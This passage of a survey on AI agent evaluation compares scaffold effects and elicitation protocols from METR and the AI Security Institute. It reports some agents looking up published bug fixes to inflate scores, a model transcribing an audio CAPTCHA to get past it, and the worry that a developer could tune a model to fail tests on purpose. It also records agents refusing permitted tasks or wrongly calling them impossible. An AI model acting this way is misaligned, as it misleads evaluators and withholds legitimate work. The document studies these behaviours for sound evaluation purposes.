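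Liu and Han tested whether mini-SWE-agent keeps up with fuller scaffolds on work it was not designed for. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each scaffold on 400 spreadsheet tasks. mini-SWE-agent completed 355 and then 348, Claude Code 353 and 354, and OpenCode 352 and 355. The three also performed about equally on 150 hard data-analysis questions. For this one model, there is no sign that the fuller scaffolds were overfitted to software tasks, so using a minimal scaffold to avoid such overfitting is mostly a precaution.

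### What trained models do unaided

The strongest argument for minimal scaffolds is that post-training now teaches models to plan, test their work and recover from errors, so a scaffold no longer has to supply these habits. Guo and colleagues collected published results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that allow a comparison across model generations:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best fuller open-source scaffold | Developer's own setup |
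|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | not listed | 76.2% |

For the four Claude models, the gap between mini-SWE-agent and the best other result shrinks from 10.9 points to 7.8, 5.6 and 4.1. This trend does not by itself show that training is steadily replacing the scaffold.

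Much of the shrinkage, however, occurs because stronger models fail fewer tasks, which leaves a better scaffold less room to raise the score. mini-SWE-agent failed 47.2% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best alternative scored 10.9 points higher, a gain equal to 23% of those failures. The same calculation gives 22% for Sonnet 4, 17% for Opus 4 and 18% for Opus 4.5. By this measure, the fuller setups helped Opus 4.5 only somewhat less than they helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

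The table isn't a controlled experiment either. The 76.8% for Opus 4.5 comes from a run with extended thinking, and mini-SWE-agent scored 74.4% with a medium reasoning setting. Guo and colleagues note that developers' own figures may reflect extra computation and choosing the best of several attempts. A minimal scaffold with the same extra computation might have closed part of the gap.

The controlled comparisons from 2026 favour the minimal scaffold more. In Liu and Han's large comparison, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored about the same on average, with a 90% interval for the difference of −0.9 to 1.2 points. Claude Code trailed by 1.8 and 1.4 points with the two Qwen models and led by 1.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2.0 with Claude Opus 5.5.

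They also tested Claude Code with some of its tools removed. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36, 35 and 35 in three ordinary runs. Without the file-editing tools, when it had to edit from the command line, it solved 36 and 37. With the editing tools but no command line, it solved 34. It also solved 34 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect a difference of a few points, but the special tools clearly added little for this model on these tasks.

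*SWE-Serve* (2026), which tests engineering work on the software that runs AI models for users, gives a similar result. Its main leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent, but it also ran the top two models in their developers' scaffolds. Each model attempted 53 tasks three times in each scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 75.5% of attempts in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code. These gaps of three and nine attempts out of 159 could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the minimal scaffold held either model back.

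*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) argues that elaborate scaffolds can hold strong models back. On its research tasks, mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 68.3%. Using Opus 4.7 raised mini-SWE-agent's success rate by 11.5 points and Claude Code's by only 6.1. These results suggest the argument may be right, but Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 did about equally well in both scaffolds.

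The minimal scaffold does much worse on other tasks. Guo and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do varied work at a command line, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. The scaffold may not explain the whole 15.7-point gap, because the leaderboard entries may also differ in prompts and budgets, but the gap is large for a model that its developer had trained extensively to use tools.

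A model also can't make up for everything a minimal scaffold lacks. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, a run stops when the conversation outgrows the context window. This ended 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at Liu and Han's hard tasks, while Claude Code and OpenCode lost at most one each. Only three of the 11 were at tasks the model had passed with either of the other scaffolds, and passing those three would have added 6.7 points. Longer tasks would presumably make the problem worse.

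### When extra tools make an agent worse

Extra tools can also lower a score, which is another reason to start small. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model and the tasks the same while the scaffold grows. It uses 802 existing tasks, mostly office work done with business software, and adds tools in stages, starting with those needed by the most tasks. Each task enters at the first stage where all the tools it needs are available, and the agent repeats it at every later stage.

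Suppose a task is to find a customer's record and close an open complaint. The two tools it needs are common, so the task is included from the first stage. By the fourth stage, the agent has to pick them out of a much longer list and might choose a similar tool that changes the wrong record.

Ke and colleagues repeated the experiment with written procedures and with specialist helper agents in place of tools. They found that agents did worse on earlier tasks as the scaffold expanded. On the benchmark's measure of this loss, the largest drop was 5.3% for added tools and 34.7% for added specialists. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* project page also reports the figure for specialists. An overview in the paper gives larger figures, 12.1% for tools and 46.4% for specialists. The measure compares scores on the whole group of earlier tasks, so random changes between runs should mostly cancel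 out.

This result is weak evidence about scaffolds such as Claude Code, which had four main built-in tools in Liu and Han's setup, while the benchmark has 520. The benchmark's specialist version is also unusual, because the lead agent has no tools of its own and must delegate everything. A bare loop without the business tools would fail, since every task requires some of them. The result supports giving an agent only the tools its task needs, which may be many more than a command line.

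### o1-preview in September 2024

The main counterexample to relying on a minimal scaffold comes from METR's tests of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) summarises the tests. METR had access to an earlier version from late August, received o1-preview on 3 September and finished testing on 9 September.

In a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models on METR's set of multi-step tasks. It struggled to use tools and to respond properly to the results. But it seemed better than public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections to other people's work. These strengths would be unusual in a weak model, and METR changed the scaffold to use them. In the new scaffold, o1-preview advised other models, and the agent chose among several options at each step.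 This agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

The comparison isn't fully fair to Claude, which ran in METR's baseline scaffold without special adaptations. The new agent also had help from other models, so its score doesn't measure o1-preview alone. But METR tried the adaptations on other models too, and they had smaller and mixed effects. The basic scaffold had therefore limited o1-preview more than the others. In the notation above, g was larger for o1-preview, so using one scaffold for every model made the comparison worse.

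METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the models' capabilities because the models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small proportion of the failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of o1-preview. METR also thought more computation or a little fine-tuning would raise the results further.

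That particular weakness probably wouldn't recur now, because developers have since trained their models heavily on tool use, as mini-SWE-agent's recent results show. But a model trained in a new way may still have weaknesses that no existing scaffold allows for, and testers will know least about them just before release, when they have to report.

### Why a minimal score is a floor

Like the best-observed score, a score from a minimal scaffold is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

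If a developer in September 2024 had promised extra safeguards for any model that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on METR's tasks, o1-preview would have triggered them only with the adapted scaffold. Had it matched Claude with the basic scaffold, the developer would not have needed to try another. A high score with a minimal scaffold can therefore show that a model has reached a threshold, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

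The gap between a model's score in a minimal scaffold and its best score also varies too much for a standard correction. It was around zero for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Serve and about 16 points for GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench. A tight budget can widen it. When Liu and Han rescored finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counted any that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as failures, the model's score fell from 82.7% in both scaffolds to 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 53.5% in Claude Code, because it wrote more per task in the minimal scaffold. An agent that knew about the limit might have used fewer tokens.

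A score from a minimal scaffold is a lower limit on a model's capability only if the model did the work itself. Some of Liu and Han's early runs gave the agents internet access, and in 312 of 439 attempts the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Looking up fixes can raise a score above what the model could achieve by its own work. Liu and Han found the problem by searching the records of what the agents had typed, then threw out the results and cut off the network for every later run.

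## Testing with the developer's production scaffold

An assessor who tests a model in its production scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, measures the system people actually use and benefits from the developer's engineering without having to redo it. The usual argument for this is that the developer has fitted the model and the scaffold to each other, so a test in any other scaffold would understate what the model can do. Published comparisons differ on the size of this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nothing from Claude Code in one and 36 points in another.

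### How a model comes to fit its scaffold

A developer can change the scaffold to suit the model. *Finding the Right Fit*, which ran five models in several scaffolds, gives an example of how this can help. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 often called the file editor without including the text to insert. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, and 48 of Kimi's runs ended this way. Kimi avoided the problem in another scaffold, openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing a new file and editing an old one. A developer who knew about the problem would ship a scaffold with separate tools.

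A developer can also train the model inside the scaffold. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This can teach the model the scaffold's tool names and formats, and habits such as how long to let a command run. *Finding the Right Fit* cites results from Polar, a system that trains models through existing scaffolds without modifying them. For one model, the training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer, and 22.6 points in Codex. The likeliest explanation is that the model already knew how to use Qwen Code but still had a lot to learn about Codex.

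If this fitting works well, models should do best in their own developers' scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* tested this with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. It also ran both models in four scaffolds from other sources: OpenHands, openJiuwen, PI and DeepSeek Harness. The tasks came from TUA-Bench (general work at a command line), ALE-CLI (professional workflows) and a 63-task subset of Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line problems). Scores are out of 100:

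| Model and benchmark | Production scaffold | Average of the other four | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

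*Finding the Right Fit* compares each production scaffold with the best alternative and concludes that a developer's own scaffold is not reliably the best for its model. This comparison puts the production scaffold at a disadvantage, because each score comes from one run per task and the highest of four noisy scores is probably inflated by luck. On Terminal-Bench 4, OpenHands beat Claude Code by five tasks and PI beat Codex by three.

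The average is a better guide to the score an assessor would get by picking an independent scaffold without knowing the results. Claude Code beats it by 5 to 8 points on all three benchmarks, while Codex is always within 2 points of it. So Opus 5 seems to fit its developer's scaffold, but there is little sign that GPT-6 Astra does. One reason may be that GPT-6 Astra needs less help. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can use up the whole run, which happened in 34 runs. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI.

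*SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, also found that a Claude model did better in Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 solving 37.8% of the tasks there and 29.7% in OpenCode. But GPT-5.5 also solved more tasks in Claude Code, a competitor's product, than in the independent scaffold Cline (33.7% versus 31.2%). Some of Claude Code's advantage may therefore come from good general design rather than its fit with Claude models.

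### METR's comparison of February 2026

METR measures most of its time horizons in ReAct or Triframe. Sceptics object that Claude Code and Codex must do better because so much engineering has gone into them. In February 2026, METR tested this objection on its current tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with the horizons it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

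METR connected the two products to its tests with existing adapters. It added messages that told the agent how much of its token budget it had used, and it made the adapters retry any request to the model that timed out. It then looked for tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's own scaffold and checked the transcripts for technical faults. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It also had a language model search every run for cheating, and staff reviewed the runs the model flagged.

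METR compared the horizons using a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. The method draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, so one task may appear three times and another not at all. It then refits each agent's time horizon curve and records which agent has the longer horizon. After many draws, the share in which an agent has the longer horizon shows how strongly the data support ranking that agent higher.

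Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. This result favors Triframe but could be due to chance, since the usual standard requires one agent to win at least 97.5% of the draws. METR concluded that neither product makes a huge difference to the time horizon of these two models.

This doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. Horizon estimates are imprecise, so the comparison could easily miss a product that lengthened the horizon by a quarter. METR also compared each product with whichever of its own two scaffolds had seemed better for that model in preliminary measurements (ReAct for Opus 4.5, Triframe for GPT-5), which made it harder for the products to come out ahead. But METR looked for technical faults in tasks where the products had done badly, and correcting those could only help the products.

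The token budget could also have put Claude Code and Codex at a disadvantage. METR gave Opus 4.5 the same 8 million tokens in both scaffolds and GPT-5 the same 16 million, but the products might need more. METR plotted the horizon each agent would have had at every smaller budget, counting unfinished runs as failures. A curve that has levelled off suggests that more tokens wouldn't help. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR ran that agent again with 32 million tokens. In preliminary results, its horizon barely changed.

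The transcripts show some odd behaviour. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a user who didn't exist, for instance offering to commit its changes to the project's history. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be strongly driven to tick off the items on its list. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with an automated script that didn't print the results.

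METR also listed limits of the comparison. Its adapters were still rough, and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped the products moderately. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might use Codex much better. METR doubted that the variant would more than double the horizon, though a doubling would still be a large gain.

An earlier test partly fills this gap. In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had named after its Codex scaffold. The model's horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's own scaffold and, by a preliminary estimate, under an hour in Codex. METR couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different ways of working. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's scaffold, so an assessor who compared that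 figure with the new model's result in Codex would have concluded that the new model was less capable than GPT-5.

METR also tried a simple scaffold that automatically shortens long histories, and its preliminary estimate was again lower than with its usual scaffold. OpenAI had assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had a much better setup internally, though METR did not independently verify this assurance.

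*ResearchGym* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with AI research tasks. After considerable work to equalise conditions, it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, and found much the same overall performance and main obstacles as in its own scaffold.

### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The agent has to set up the software, run it and answer questions about the output. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested models on the benchmark's 45 hard tasks in a scaffold of its own, CORE-Agent. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in a setup that used Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account from December 2025, gives these scores for four Claude models:

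| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code, a difference far too large to be luck. The full set of tasks also cost less in Claude Code ($87) than in CORE-Agent ($169), according to two of the leaderboard's results pages, *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

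The team then checked the remaining failures by hand. It accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks with faulty grading, such as penalties for tiny rounding differences, and dropped a ninth task because a dataset was no longer online. This raised the score in Claude Code to 95%, with two failures left. The 95% shouldn't be compared directly with CORE-Agent's 42%, because the team reported no such regrading of the CORE-Agent run. If all eight corrections had also helped CORE-Agent, it would have solved 27 of the remaining 44 tasks, or 61%, which is still 34 points lower.

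*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later introduced a corrected version of the benchmark, on which Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code. Other agents scored higher, and the best one solved every task.

The leaderboard team wasn't sure why Claude Code did so much better, but offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. The second hypothesis would explain why Opus 4.5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.1, in CORE-Agent. Tuning the 4.5 models can't explain why the older Sonnet 4 gained 13 points in Claude Code.

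### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a set of software engineering tasks that are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, and argues from this gap that scaffolds can matter more than models.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the leaderboard run by the company that created the benchmark, confirms the lower figure. It lists Opus 4.5 at 45.89%, plus or minus 3.6 points, on 731 public tasks. Scale ran the model in the SWE-agent scaffold.

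The higher figure is much harder to trace. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* took it from Morph, a company that sells a code search tool. Quesma (2026) also lists 55.4% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but marks it as self-reported. Morph (2026) now gives 55.4% as the score of a later model, Opus 4.6, in internal tests before it added the search tool, so the figure may not be for Opus 4.5.

Other groups have reported scores for the same model. In *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, Joobandi (2026) ran it in Claude Code on behalf of Augment Code, which sells a competing agent. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), which introduces another scaffold, cites the score in Anthropic's system card for the model.

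| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Anthropic's own scaffold | 52.0% | *Confucius Code Agent* |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents*, from Morph |

Without the doubtful last row, the scores span about 6 points and a bare command line does as well as Anthropic's own scaffold, so most of the reported gap seems to come from a low score in SWE-agent. Joobandi had a commercial reason to want Claude Code to do badly, but the Terminus-2 result doesn't depend on his test.

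Leaked answers don't explain the low score either. CAIS found that agents with an unrestricted command line could look up the published fix in a project's history or on the internet, and it blocked both routes in its own tests. SWE-agent originally left the history visible, which could only have raised its score.

By contrast, OpenAI's models scored clearly higher on the same benchmark with a production scaffold. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 rose from 50.5% in Terminus-2 to 54.7% in Codex. The smaller versions gained much more, with GPT-5.4 mini rising from 38.3% to 50.7% and GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. The largest gain was about 25 points, for GPT-5.

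### Why the results differ

METR's test could easily have missed gains of the size seen with Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. METR's formula can roughly convert those gains into time horizons. If β is 1, the odds of success on a task equal the horizon divided by the task's length, so the horizon grows in proportion to the odds. A rise from 45.9% to 49.8% multiplies the odds by about 1.17, which would lengthen the horizon by about a sixth. Even the doubtful 55.4% would lengthen it by less than half.

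On CORE-Bench, by contrast, going from 19 successes and 26 failures to 35 successes and 10 failures multiplied the odds of success by 4.8. METR would surely have noticed a nearly fivefold difference in horizon. Both tests used the same model and the same production scaffold, apart from the version of Claude Code, so the different results must come from the tasks or from the scaffolds that Claude Code was compared with.

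CORE-Agent's design probably explains most of the 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained with Claude Code. CORE-Agent contained detailed guidance that suited less capable models, and its developers had created the benchmark when the best agents scored about 20%. METR's ReAct gives the model little instruction. If Opus 4.5 had gained the 36 points mainly because Anthropic had fitted it to Claude Code, it should also have gained something over ReAct.

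The tasks may explain some of the rest. Users of Claude Code routinely need to get someone else's code to run. METR's tasks also include research problems and puzzles with limited resources, where habits from everyday programming can do harm, as with the wasted queries.

None of this explains why GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2 on SWE-bench Pro, but no higher in Codex than in Triframe on METR's tasks. Terminus-2 may have suited GPT-5 worse than Triframe, which has repeated planning and rating steps. Running GPT-5 in all three scaffolds on the same tasks would test this.

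### The case for testing what users get

The best reason to test in the production scaffold is that developers who release a model usually also release it inside a product. Scientists using Claude Code in December 2025 had an agent that could reproduce most of the papers in CORE-Bench, regardless of the model's score in the CORE-Agent scaffold. An assessment of how a release would affect ordinary use should describe the agent that users will have.

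Testing in the product also lets outsiders check a developer's own claims, which a test in another scaffold can't do. CAIS measured 52.1% for GPT-5.4 nano in Codex, close to the 52.4% OpenAI had reported, but its 54.7% for the full GPT-5.4 was 3 points below OpenAI's figure.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had assumed that it could learn about any model by running it in the same scaffold. After the CORE-Bench result, the team began to consider looking for scaffolds that work well with particular models. It also argued that developers have a lasting advantage because they can fine-tune their models to work in their own scaffolds.

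Outsiders have caught up despite that advantage. *Confucius Code Agent* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro in the paper's scaffold, above OpenAI's official result. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.7%, slightly above Anthropic's published result for the larger Opus 4.5.

### Objections and replies

Developers build production scaffolds mostly for people who check on the agent as it works, while an assessment usually runs without anyone watching. METR offers this as a reason why Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds. When an agent asks the user a question, it is a minor interruption in normal work, but it can end the run in an unattended test.

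*Finding the Right Fit* describes a case of this with GPT-6 Astra. During a web task, the model met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the CAPTCHA. Two of them then ended the run, and the model received no credit. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted the model to continue with the original task. The model then installed speech recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and finished the task.

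An assessor could add a message like openJiuwen's to a production scaffold, and METR expected small changes of this kind to help moderately. But the modified scaffold would no longer be exactly what users get. It is needed for testing whether the model can get past a CAPTCHA, but an assessor who wants to know how the product behaves should count the request for help as good behaviour.

The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids production scaffolds. It argues that these products change between releases, after which nobody can reproduce earlier scores, and that the scores reflect the product's engineering as well as the model. It instead runs every model in one published scaffold, with no model-specific code.

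Recording the version number partly solves this. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard lists the exact release for each run, and its entries show how quickly these products change. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex 0.145.0, and GPT-6 Astra ran in both 0.153.3 and 0.159.2. On the leaderboard's strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of the checkpoints in the earlier release and 14.8% in the later one. The second run also used a lower reasoning setting, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the update. In Liu and Han's experiment, a year-old release of Claude Code solved about as many tasks as the current one, which suggests that updates may matter less than feared.

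Closed products are also harder to study. Claude Code's records, for example, omit its own instructions. *Confucius Code Agent* left Claude Code out of its comparison on SWE-bench Pro because the product had no interface that worked with its test environment. The difficulty is mostly a matter of effort, since METR and Joobandi both managed to run Claude Code. Codex is easier to study because OpenAI publishes its code.

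The most serious objection is that someone who wants to use a model for an attack doesn't have to use the developer's product. With direct access to the model, they can choose any scaffold, remove the steps that ask a user for permission and try several setups until one works. A low score in the production scaffold is therefore weak evidence of what such a person could achieve. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, at least one independent scaffold beat Codex on every benchmark.

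A determined attacker may still start with the production scaffold, because it is easy to install and often very good. On CORE-Bench, it revealed abilities that did not show up with a scaffold built by the benchmark's researchers. An assessor worried about misuse should therefore include the production scaffold in the tests.

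## Testing with the strongest known elicitation

An assessor worried about misuse can go beyond the production scaffold and aim for the strongest known elicitation. That means trying several scaffolds, as an attacker might, and combining them with other methods such as fine-tuning.

### The best result so far and the best possible result

Earlier, M(m) stood for the best score that model m could reach in any scaffold with a fixed budget. Here, M also covers fine-tuning and every other method, and K(m, t) is the model's best documented score as of date t. If the scores are accurate, K can't exceed M and can't fall over time. Testers can find K by searching published results and running their own experiments, but they can't find M this way.

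The score from the strongest known elicitation can rise a lot in a few months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a grid of coloured squares, in which the agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing. Its score, out of 100, counts only completed levels and gives less credit to agents that needed more actions than people did. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games in a simple scaffold. Even that score depends on keeping the model's reasoning between turns and shortening long histories, two settings that OpenAI says tripled its results. With scaffolds that people developed for these games, the same model scores 100.

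An assessor who used only the simple scaffold would have measured a score about 60 points below the best known result of 100. That result may be somewhat high, because the developers of Tycho, one of the scaffolds that reached it, used all the public games to choose between versions. Tycho's score on new games could be lower.

### METR's guidelines

METR, formerly ARC Evals, set out a procedure for this kind of testing in March 2024. It is meant to estimate the capabilities people could plausibly get from a model with a moderate amount of further work, without testers having to do all of that work first.

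METR gives three reasons not to test a model exactly as it comes. Someone who steals the model, or who works for its developer, could fine-tune it. Users of a widely released model will try many prompts and tools. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to hide from testers who try to elicit it.

Testers begin with basic elicitation, in which they fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks that are too long for its context window. A new model needs more of this work if it is noticeably worse than older models at basics such as following the tool format. METR had this problem with o1-preview.

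The testers then run the agent on a development set, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three types.

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability and has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug might cut off part of the task instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. An attentive non-expert can usually spot these failures, and they tend to recur in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's request for help with a CAPTCHA counts as a spurious failure because METR's list includes waiting for a reply from a person who isn't there.

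A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in a long run. METR also counts a failure as real if the right tool would fix it but would take a lot of work to build, so a real failure doesn't mean the model could never do the task.

A trade-off is a failure with an easy fix that might do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step for mistakes can run out of tokens on a long task, but if testers tell it to check less, it may make more errors on short ones. Similarly, Qwen3.8-27B lost some runs in mini-SWE-agent because the history outgrew the context window. Summarizing the history would have kept those runs going, but might have dropped a detail that the agent needed later.

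The type determines what testers may do on the test set:

| Failure type | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix every one | Repair and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Make a good-faith effort to fix the major ones | Leave as a failure |
| Trade-off | Fix the major ones without overfitting | Either treat as spurious, or leave as a failure after the development work |

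These labels can change a score substantially. Suppose an agent passes 18 of 40 test tasks, or 45%. Of its 22 failures, 6 are spurious, 11 are real and 5 are trade-offs. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 24 passes, or 60%. Repairing and rerunning them might turn only four into successes, which gives 55%. If the testers label the trade-offs as spurious too and count both groups as successes, the score rises to 29 passes, or 72.5%. Rerunning is more accurate, but counting failures as successes takes less work and tends to overstate the score.

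A developer that wanted a low score would therefore have a motive to label failures as real. METR addresses this with an outside reviewer who reads the transcripts of the test runs. Every run that counts as a failure needs a written explanation. If the same failure appeared on the development set, the testers must have tried to fix it there, unless it was not among the five biggest causes of failure. METR also lists warning signs. A score that falls after testers exclude or rerun some runs suggests gaming, because those corrections are meant to remove faults that lower the score. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting.

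Testers may stop when they have fixed every spurious failure on the development set and dealt with all other major types of failure. They may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes of failure if new ones keep appearing. The second condition keeps the work finite but lets testers stop while fixable failures remain.

Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. For METR, the first statement means only that the testers know of no approach that would predictably produce a large gain. Another team might still find one within a week by trying a hundred strategies. A team that had tried nothing could honestly make the same statement, so its value depends on the testers' work on the development set. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by asking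 another team to beat the score.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure are distinct in practice. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### What testers find in the transcripts

The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* provides some of the best evidence that repairable failures are common. The institute ran ReAct agents based on nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts.

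One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages were to the effect that the task was impossible to solve with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to call one every turn.

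Most of these would count as spurious failures in METR's scheme. But the percentages don't convert directly into points on a score, because an agent that refuses in a tenth of its attempts would have failed some of those tasks anyway. Testers can only find out how much a repair raises the score by making it and running the tasks again.

Faulty tasks can also hide an agent's ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined runs by 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which stronger models did worse. Language models then judged whether the agent deserved to pass, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

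Half of the tasks had faults. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average rate at which agents passed a task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. The faulty tasks had added almost nothing to the original average, since removing them would have doubled it to 41.6% if agents had never passed one five times in a row. The corrected figure may be slightly high, because a search among failed tasks tends to miss faults that let agents pass when they should fail.

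No scaffold could have fixed the wrong reference answers, and a team that tuned one on those tasks might have spent weeks training its agent to match them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes whether the agent can do the task from whether the evaluation worked as intended. Elicitation depends on answering both questions.

Having a strong model read every transcript usually costs less than running the agent, even though transcripts can be as long as novels. Kirgis and colleagues answer the concern that this review may use up money better spent on more runs by arguing that the reviewing model goes through each transcript only a few times, while an agent processes its history again at every step.

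### The AI Security Institute's protocol

METR's guidelines describe one evaluation from start to finish. The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist, designed so that its teams can compare and reuse one another's elicitation experiments. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage, in which information about the final test tasks gets into the development work. For scaffolds, the checklist covers fixing egregious failures, using external tools properly and working through the prompting techniques that might help.

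Researchers at the institute also report what didn't work. This saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments and shows how many attempts it took to get a reported best score.

The institute uses elicitation to model particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of their field and computing resources. A novice might manage little more than a production scaffold and a few prompts. A well-funded group could run several copies of a model together, and might also be able to fine-tune one. A score that took a team of specialists a month to reach therefore doesn't measure what a novice could do with the model.

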